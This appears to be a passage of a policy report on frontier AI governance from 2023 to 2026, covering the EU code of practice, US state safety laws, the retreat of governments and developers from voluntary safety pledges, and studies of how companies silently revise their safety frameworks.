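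### The European Union's code

The EU had already passed its AI Act when California was debating SB 1047. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. It gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission asked independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation.

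Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, civil society groups and governments, but they did not have equal access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most others sent written comments or joined very large online meetings. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this favoured the technology companies.

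The companies did not get everything they wanted. They complained that compulsory external evaluation went beyond the Act. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, the final code still requires it unless a new model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. A determined company might use the second exception to avoid external evaluation.

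The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. But Meta still had to obey the Act itself, and this gave the experts more bargaining power than White House officials had in 2023.

The code also covers more than SB 53. The Act's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and the code includes risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. CSIS thinks the European and American texts developed together because the same companies, academics and civil society groups worked on several of them, and it doubts that the American states were simply copying Europe. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a vice-chair for the EU code and co-wrote the report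 of Newsom's working group. Some of the groups also shared donors. CSIS found nobody from the Global South in this circle.

### The moratorium, New York and Illinois

In May 2025, while the Californians were rewriting SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters, including many technology companies and investors, said that fifty sets of rules would slow American firms. State officials from both parties objected, as did groups concerned with children's safety and artists' rights.

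Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, then abandoned the deal because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The campaigners who wanted frontier safety laws benefited from an alliance with people such as Blackburn, whose main concern was not catastrophic risk.

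New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, during the debate in Congress. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, had begun with a stricter bill. CSIS reports that they dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition and that the bill also lost its whistleblower protections. The version that passed still allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

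Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. It adopted California's revenue threshold, and its maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The changes fit Finnemore and Sikkink's account of later adopters conforming to an established norm, but Hochul may instead have been responding to companies, which had a practical reason to want one set of rules.

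Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Like California's law, it protects whistleblowers and normally gives developers 15 days to report incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. It also requires developers to get third-party evaluations, which California and New York do not. CSIS concludes from the American record that the strictest proposals fail and that bills resembling existing industry practice become law. Illinois is a partial exception, which suggests that legislators can pass a stricter provision once the less controversial duties are law elsewhere.

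The number of companies these laws affect is uncertain. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The count is probably far too low, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Anthropic, which has no model in the count, assumed in its letter supporting SB 53 that the law would cover the company.

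### Did public opinion move legislators?

Supporters of SB 1047 said that 77% of California voters backed them, a figure from a poll by one of the bill's sponsors. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the poll asked about a proposal to require companies to test AI models for safety risks. Few people would oppose that, so the result does not show that 77% wanted audits, shutdown controls and a new state board.

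The bill's opponents also used poll wording that favoured their side. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28% supported SB 1047 and 46% opposed it, but the question included warnings about fines for small start-ups and jobs leaving California. Most people had probably never heard of the bill, so their answers depended heavily on the description they had just read.

Polls that did not ask about a particular bill are more useful. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these, 58% chose not far enough and 21% chose too far. The poll shows a general wish for more regulation, but it did not measure how much people cared about it compared with prices or healthcare.

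In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. More than 100,000 people later signed. The institute also reported that, in its survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until proven safe and controllable.

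Public opinion does not seem to have driven legislation. The polls gave Newsom good reason to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it, and his veto message does not mention them. Public support for regulation had not obviously grown when he signed SB 53 a year later, but the bill was much weaker. Hochul agreed to soften the RAISE Act within two months of the superintelligence statement. None of the three state laws prohibits superintelligence, or even requires a developer to pause.

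Wiener and the sponsors cited public support, but they were already committed to the bill. They could use the polls to try to persuade undecided colleagues, but no available record shows a legislator changing position because of a poll. Public opinion may still have limited what politicians could do. Newsom promised a new law in the same message that rejected the bill, and it would have been awkward for him to tell voters that AI needed no safeguards. The moratorium vote is probably the best evidence of public influence, because senators faced organised groups of parents, artists and state officials who knew which laws they stood to lose.

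## 2025 to early 2026: Governments change priorities and developers loosen pledges

While American states were turning company frameworks into law, the national governments that had collected the 2023 pledges were losing interest in them. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, and both then removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready.

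### The end of Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 Biden-era actions that Trump revoked together. Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, comes 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump objects to diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and the overregulation of businesses, but does not mention AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, wrote that Trump's side had signalled the repeal during the transition, out of concern that Biden's order stifled innovation.

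Developers no longer had to report their most powerful models and test results to the government. But federal agencies had spent more than a year carrying out Biden's order, and revoking it did not cancel their work. Three days later, Trump issued a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything the agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". The order contains no argument against the view that advanced AI might be dangerous, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

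### The Paris summit

France had changed the focus of the summits before Trump returned to office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who went to the Paris summit, describes it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. After being chosen as host, France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for the meeting, but participants had to arrange their own sessions to present them, in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of Yoshua Bengio's safety report in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the community that lost out, so he was bound to be disappointed, but he adds that the organisers gave little time to present-day harms either.

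The closing statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), supports his account. It has 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union. It covers digital divides, jobs and energy use, and does not mention catastrophic harm or frontier models. The signatories "reaffirmed" their commitment to a United Nations dialogue on AI, but used the weaker diplomatic verb "note" for the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul.

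Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text leaves out existential risk but discusses the other two subjects. The United States did not sign it and, according to the Law Gazette, never gave a reason.

Vice President JD Vance came close to giving one in his speech. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) reports that he told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies. Critics of the 2023 White House pledge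 had shared that worry, but many of them wanted rules written in public, while Vance wanted fewer rules.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who contributed to Bengio's report, had some sympathy for Vance. He told Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, that Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. But he thought companies would take more risks if governments explicitly disavowed safety.

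Britain refused for what seemed the opposite reason. A government spokesperson, quoted in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Downing Street insisted that "this isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

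The complaint was accurate, since the statement never mentions national security. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote, had also been vague about governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. A British AI trade body welcomed the refusal partly because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners. American pressure, or a wish to avoid annoying Washington, probably played some part, though no public document shows it.

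### New names for the testing institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He had mocked Rishi Sunak's inaction while in opposition, but now told an audience in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". It also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team there to study criminal misuse. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias.

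The institute kept testing whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also kept working on loss of human control, the subject that safety researchers cared about most. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists were studying how AI could undermine human control. The ethics researchers therefore lost more from the renaming than the people who had warned of catastrophe did.

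The legal scholar Rachovitsa takes a harsher view in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, arguing that both institutes now look only at security risks. She points out that the British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material. She is right about the vocabulary, but she defines security as protection against outside threats and malicious people, and Kyle's remarks on losing control are hard to fit into that definition.

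The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security for too long. CAISI could still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also wanted it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and resist foreign regulation of American technology, two tasks that had little to do with the 2023 commitments.

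Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a reaction welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from managing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. Both have a point, because the testing continued but for a different reason.

Cooperation between the institutes suffered more than domestic testing did. According to Rachovitsa, Britain and the United States proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, and the other members refused. The Americans then stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while the British helped lead both. She also reports that American officials told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of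 them. The head of South Korea's institute replied that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

### The Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the series began with existential risk but had come to focus on AI's effects in the real world. In her headline for *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) mentioned a "$200 billion boost" alongside the declaration.

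This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China, according to ThePrint (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. Other sources counted more, up to the 91 endorsers in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, probably because some endorsers signed late. The declaration contained no concrete commitments. A central sentence called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", whereas the Paris statement had called for AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy".

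The governments also backed several voluntary projects. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists a "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, the project closest to the earlier summits' work on testing. It also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that joined a separate set of "frontier commitments". The companies promised to share data on how people use AI, a subject nobody at Bletchley had treated as urgent. *Time* found no overt mention in these commitments of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on risk.

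In 2023, "frontier" referred to models that might threaten public safety. At Delhi, it described the companies that signed and was not tied to any dangerous capability or threshold.

"We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said the day before the declaration came out. The United States could still sign it the next day because it imposed no rules.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause

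Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals were doing, except in an extreme emergency. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor (2026) gave the motive in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

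If a new model could guide someone through making a pathogen, and Anthropic's security team needed another four months to protect the weights, the company would have had to wait under the 2023 text but could carry on under the 2026 text if a rival had a similar model. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so this exception would apply most of the time, including when the pressure to cut corners was greatest.

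Some of this reasoning was present from the start. ARC Evals had also allowed an exception when rivals posed a danger, but only if the developer admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy relies on published Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Outsiders may learn more from these about the company's plans and its view of the dangers than they did from the old policy, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

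Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), which fairly describes Anthropic's text. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. In those, Anthropic had agreed not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold, with no exception for what competitors did.

The best defence of the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But every developer can use that argument, and each would judge for itself whether it was far enough ahead. The year before, Anthropic had itself warned Californian legislators about the effect of competition.

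### Why support fell away

The change of government best explains why Trump revoked Biden's order. He did so on his first day, along with dozens of orders on unrelated subjects, and didn't single out AI for criticism. A Democratic president would almost certainly have kept it. But a change of government is a poor explanation for what happened in Britain and France. Labour had governed Britain since July 2024 and did not rename the institute until three days after Vance's speech, while France had turned its summit towards investment independently of Trump.

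Competition with China explains much of the language. Trump's second order made "dominance" the aim of policy, and Vance warned other countries against working with "authoritarian regimes". But competition cannot by itself explain why the policy changed in January 2025, because the rivalry was just as real in 2023, when Biden was restricting exports of advanced chips to China while asking companies for safety tests. The rivalry also gave officials a reason to keep testing. In Munich, Kyle cited the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek and told his institute to test models "wherever they come from", and CAISI got a similar job.

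There is less evidence that industry lobbying influenced these decisions. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift". This shows that a powerful lobby agreed with the policy, but not that it influenced it. The official analysis of California's SB 53 tied amendments to opponents' concerns, but no similar document has come to light for the revocation or for Paris. Not all the companies wanted the testing to end, since industry groups were among those who supported keeping the American institute.

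Commercial rivalry best explains Anthropic's rewrite, because the new condition is about competitors. But the governments' retreat probably made the rewrite more likely. A company might accept a costly rule for a few years if it expected a law to bind everyone to the same rule, and by 2026 no such federal law was in sight. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at about the same time, so it had not given up every position that could cost it money.

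### Were the experts sidelined?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William and Mary, Kalish (2025) uses Haas's theory of epistemic communities to examine why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China, comparing the two countries between 2015 and 2024. He argues that the movement had many of the features Haas described, such as shared expertise and international links, but that states push such experts aside when their advice conflicts with strategic aims.

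In Kalish's account, American officials were receptive under Biden, until political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate took over. The Chinese state supported ethical principles and gave some experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. If experts lost ground in two such different political systems, the American election cannot be the whole explanation.

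Kalish's cases end in 2024, too early to judge what lasted. A Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, gives a less bleak account. A small group of Chinese scientists began raising concerns in the late 2010s, and by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the extinction statement they helped make safety a legitimate subject for policy. Although safety still ranked below economic growth, as Kalish would expect, Chinese experts with international contacts built CnAISDA after the summit, which gave them an institution that could take part in discussions abroad.

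The experience of the British and American institutes suggests a narrower version of his argument. Governments kept the advice that served national security, such as to test whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but dropped or ignored advice that would have slowed their own companies. This fits Haas's expectation that experts matter most while leaders are unsure of their interests, since by 2025 leaders in both countries had decided what they wanted from AI.

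### Accepted or only endorsed

Finnemore and Sikkink identify a norm by how people justify departing from it. By that test, the 2023 norm still had some influence in Britain, which defended its refusal to sign the Paris statement by saying the text was too weak on security. Vance, speaking for the country where most of the leading developers are based, instead attacked the norm itself. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm had lost the support of a critical state, and no number of signatures at Delhi could make up for that.

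The promises of 2023 and 2024 also set the expectations that outsiders should test powerful models for dangerous abilities and that developers should hold back models they could not make safe. The expectation of outside testing survived a hostile administration and two name changes, so it was probably more than a gesture. At Seoul, sixteen companies had endorsed holding back unsafe models, but the company that first wrote this into a policy withdrew its own version when keeping it seemed likely to put the company behind its competitors.

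Of the two, testing was much easier to accept. Neither institute could stop a release, and the British one had promised not to try, so by early 2026 nobody knew whether either government would stand by a test result that a developer disliked.

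## Whether developers kept their commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, so strictly speaking it changed the promise rather than broke it. A developer that always rewrites a promise before it becomes hard to keep can truthfully say it has kept every commitment in force. Researchers have therefore looked at what companies say they did, how much they originally promised, and how those promises changed. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the companies' own published documents.

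### Scores on the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues gave the signatories of the 2023 White House pledge an average score of 53%, but scores varied widely between companies. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple met four, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

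The researchers took the wording of the indicators directly from the pledge. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the pledge was vague. For instance, it committed companies to "advancing privacy" without specifying what would count.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and even if the other two that scored above zero had done equally well, the average would have been below 21%. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that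 they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

A zero for reward schemes is stronger evidence of a broken commitment than a zero for security. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one will advertise it, but a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it. Companies may also be unable to disclose what they have shared with governments or with each other. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so the scores probably understate compliance with the others. The researchers also warn that companies often delete documents or bury them in their websites.

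Other parts of the method inflate the companies' scores. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies built no models that produced either and got credit anyway. The other half averaged 84%. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

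The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded days after the pledge, ranked highest. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on how to carry out such commitments, which may have helped. But its members build many of the most capable models, so the pledge suited them better from the start.

None of these scores shows that the pledge changed what companies did, because a company could score well for something it was already doing in 2022. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report publicly after six months on what they did about each commitment, partly to make the pledge's effect easier to judge.

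### What the frameworks commit companies to

One easily checked promise from the 2024 Seoul summit was that every signatory would publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

They then scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Scores ran from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

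The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. They used words like "severe" without defining them. They did better on saying who decides whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

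A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. This suggests that the youth of the field, which the researchers partly blame for the low scores, doesn't fully explain them. Smaller developers made some of the best commitments, perhaps because they were less likely to have to carry them out.

These scores measure how specific and firm the documents are, so a company can score well and still ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public account of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. According to an assessment they cite, Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for cyber capabilities that xAI had set in a draft of its framework. The final version, published the month after the model's release,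 contained no such thresholds.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The study's researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of them had also co-written the paper they took their criteria from. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

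Low scores here also make compliance harder to study, because a company that has said only that it "may" pause development does not break its commitment by continuing.

### The silent revision rate

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how frameworks change and whether companies disclose the changes. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, how firmly it bound the company or what would happen if a model failed a test. Rewording alone did not count.

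For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment, or the group of commitments it belonged to, but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. If the account mentioned neither, the change was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

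strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In its 2026 revision, for example, Microsoft made 21 material changes to its framework. It announced three, partially announced five and did not mention 13. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 18 ÷ 21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Microsoft did not mention, is 13 ÷ 21, or 62%. One partially announced change was to how often Microsoft would discuss improving the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft said only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could not tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

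| Finding | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on the strict reading | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Silent on the lenient reading | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Weakenings that were silent, strict reading | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings that were silent, strict reading | 28 of 54 | 52% |

The 75% figure covers all twelve pairs. The others cover only eight, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

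Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The next version of its framework left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment in its first policy with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu could not find this change in the company's account of the revision. A later version still promised to pause training if security was inadequate, but Anthropic had begun to loosen its pause commitment well over a year before openly giving it up.

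Companies announced some large retreats from their commitments. Meta's changelog records that the company changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words but, on a strict reading, did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest. California's SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of changes as well.

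### How far to trust the revision figures

The finding that 75% of changes were weakenings covers only changes to existing commitments and leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If we include these, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Some additions may be trivial, since Zhu counted even a statement that a company "may" do something as a commitment, and 57 of them came from a single Meta revision.

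The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is also less certain than it looks. On the lenient reading it almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but described weakenings less clearly when they did mention them. One of Zhu's rules may have widened the gap on the strict reading. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as a weakening, so a company that described only the improvement was treated as not having announced the change. The statistical test of the gap also treats all the changes as independent, although many came from the same revision and changelog. The gap does appear in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those seven contained only two or four strengthenings.

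A Claude model first coded the 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of the codes individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 found one error. Claude models also ran every later test of whether another coder would agree, and no second human coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policies accounted for more of the material changes than any other company's. Nothing suggests that this biased the results in Anthropic's favour, but using human coders or another company's model would have removed the doubt.

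Agreement was strong on whether a change was material and on its direction, but weak on whether the company had announced it, which the silent revision rate depends on. On that question, two further Claude models agreed with Zhu's codes at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. They mostly disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate barely changed.

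The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting. It falls to 49% if one counts whole sections of a framework and treats a section as announced when the company announced any change in it. Even so, a reader who relies on a company's changelog will probably miss a large share of the changes.

### A game in which pledges hold

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to model two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has won.

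In one of their settings, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a careful developer needs to win it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%. Two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each per round. If only one is careless, it wins the whole prize sooner, which is worth 150 per round, but it loses everything half the time, so it can expect 75. Two careless developers can expect half of that each. Leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way, the first developer's payoffs are:

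| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| First developer is careless | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were careful. More generally, if a careless developer is *s* times as fast, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*, but carelessness still tends to spread when that chance is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%, and above 78% developers choose to be careful without outside pressure.

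Han and colleagues then let developers offer each other a promise of safety before the race. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment, but one that promises and then cheats loses speed. The penalty comes either from its partner, which also loses some speed by imposing it, or from an outside institution. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers who tended to copy whichever strategy earned the most.

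In the model, promises worked well when punishment slowed the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. Between the two limits, most developers came to keep their promises and punish cheats. They took precautions only with partners who had also promised, so refusing to promise gave nobody an advantage over them. When the danger was low, most developers declined to promise and took risks, which was the best outcome in the model. Punishing every careless developer, including those who had promised nothing, would have slowed them down for no benefit. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived.

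Real pledges lack most of the conditions that made the promises work:

- **A penalty.** The White House and Seoul pledges had none, and the fines under SB 53 would hardly slow a large developer down.
- **Detection.** Developers in the model find out at once when a partner cheats, while Wang and colleagues often could not tell whether a company had done what it promised.
- **A mutual promise.** Anthropic's current promise to pause depends on its rivals' progress, but no rival has promised it anything in return.
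- **Fixed terms.** Nobody in the model can rewrite a promise halfway through the race.

The model therefore gives little reason to expect developers to keep an unenforced pledge when competition is close. It also doesn't show that a one-in-three chance of disaster is acceptable. In the model, the only harm from a disaster is that the careless developer loses its winnings, so the calculation of what is best for everyone leaves out harm to the public.

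### How organisations drift

Competition explains why executives might abandon a promise deliberately, but organisations can also drift from their rules without anyone deciding to. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept of normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. People depart from a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and they come to regard the departure as normal.

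Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets for years. Because each damaged flight returned safely, managers grew more confident that the damage was acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. The night before the disaster, the engineers who wanted to postpone the launch had to prove it was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove it was safe. In Vaughan's account, these managers were competent and sincerely believed in their decision.

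Barkett and colleagues think AI developers face similar pressures, since each release that causes no disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Companies also write and run most of their own safety tests. The researchers compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the work for the American regulator before two of the airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

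Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's ideas, means that the division of labour prevents anyone from seeing the whole problem. In a company with a safety framework, the security team might know why one paragraph changed and the policy team might know why another did, while the person who writes the changelog knows only the main themes. Zhu contrasts this with decoupling, a term from organisational sociology for keeping what an organisation shows outsiders separate from what it does.

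| Explanation | What we would expect to see in revised frameworks |
|---|---|
| Competition without penalties | Companies loosen costly promises when rivals catch up or loosen theirs |
| Structural secrecy | Changelogs have gaps, which affect improvements and retreats about equally |
| Decoupling | Companies publicise what they add and say less about what they loosen |
| Normalisation of deviance | Rules become more permissive as uneventful releases accumulate |
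| Learning | Changes follow new evidence about safety and may go in either direction |

Zhu thinks that structural secrecy explains why so many accounts describe a group of changes without listing them, and that decoupling explains why weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weaker because the difference nearly vanishes on the lenient reading. Zhu also suggests an innocent explanation, that changelog writers may simply be proud of the new measures.

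It is even harder to show that AI companies have come to treat deviance as normal. Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof" and that the full evidence for such drift appears only after a disaster. All three of their main cases ended badly, so those cases cannot show how often organisations drift in this way and recover. They also concede that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Zhu thanks Barkett for early discussions of the revision study, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

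### Revision as learning

Companies can reasonably say that they wrote their first frameworks with little experience and have since learned which promises were badly designed. A company that finds a test useless should drop it, even though Zhu would record this as a weakening. Stelling and colleagues accept that some revisions may reflect learning, and that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does internally. If the first frameworks were generally too strict, companies revising them in good faith would weaken more commitments than they strengthened.

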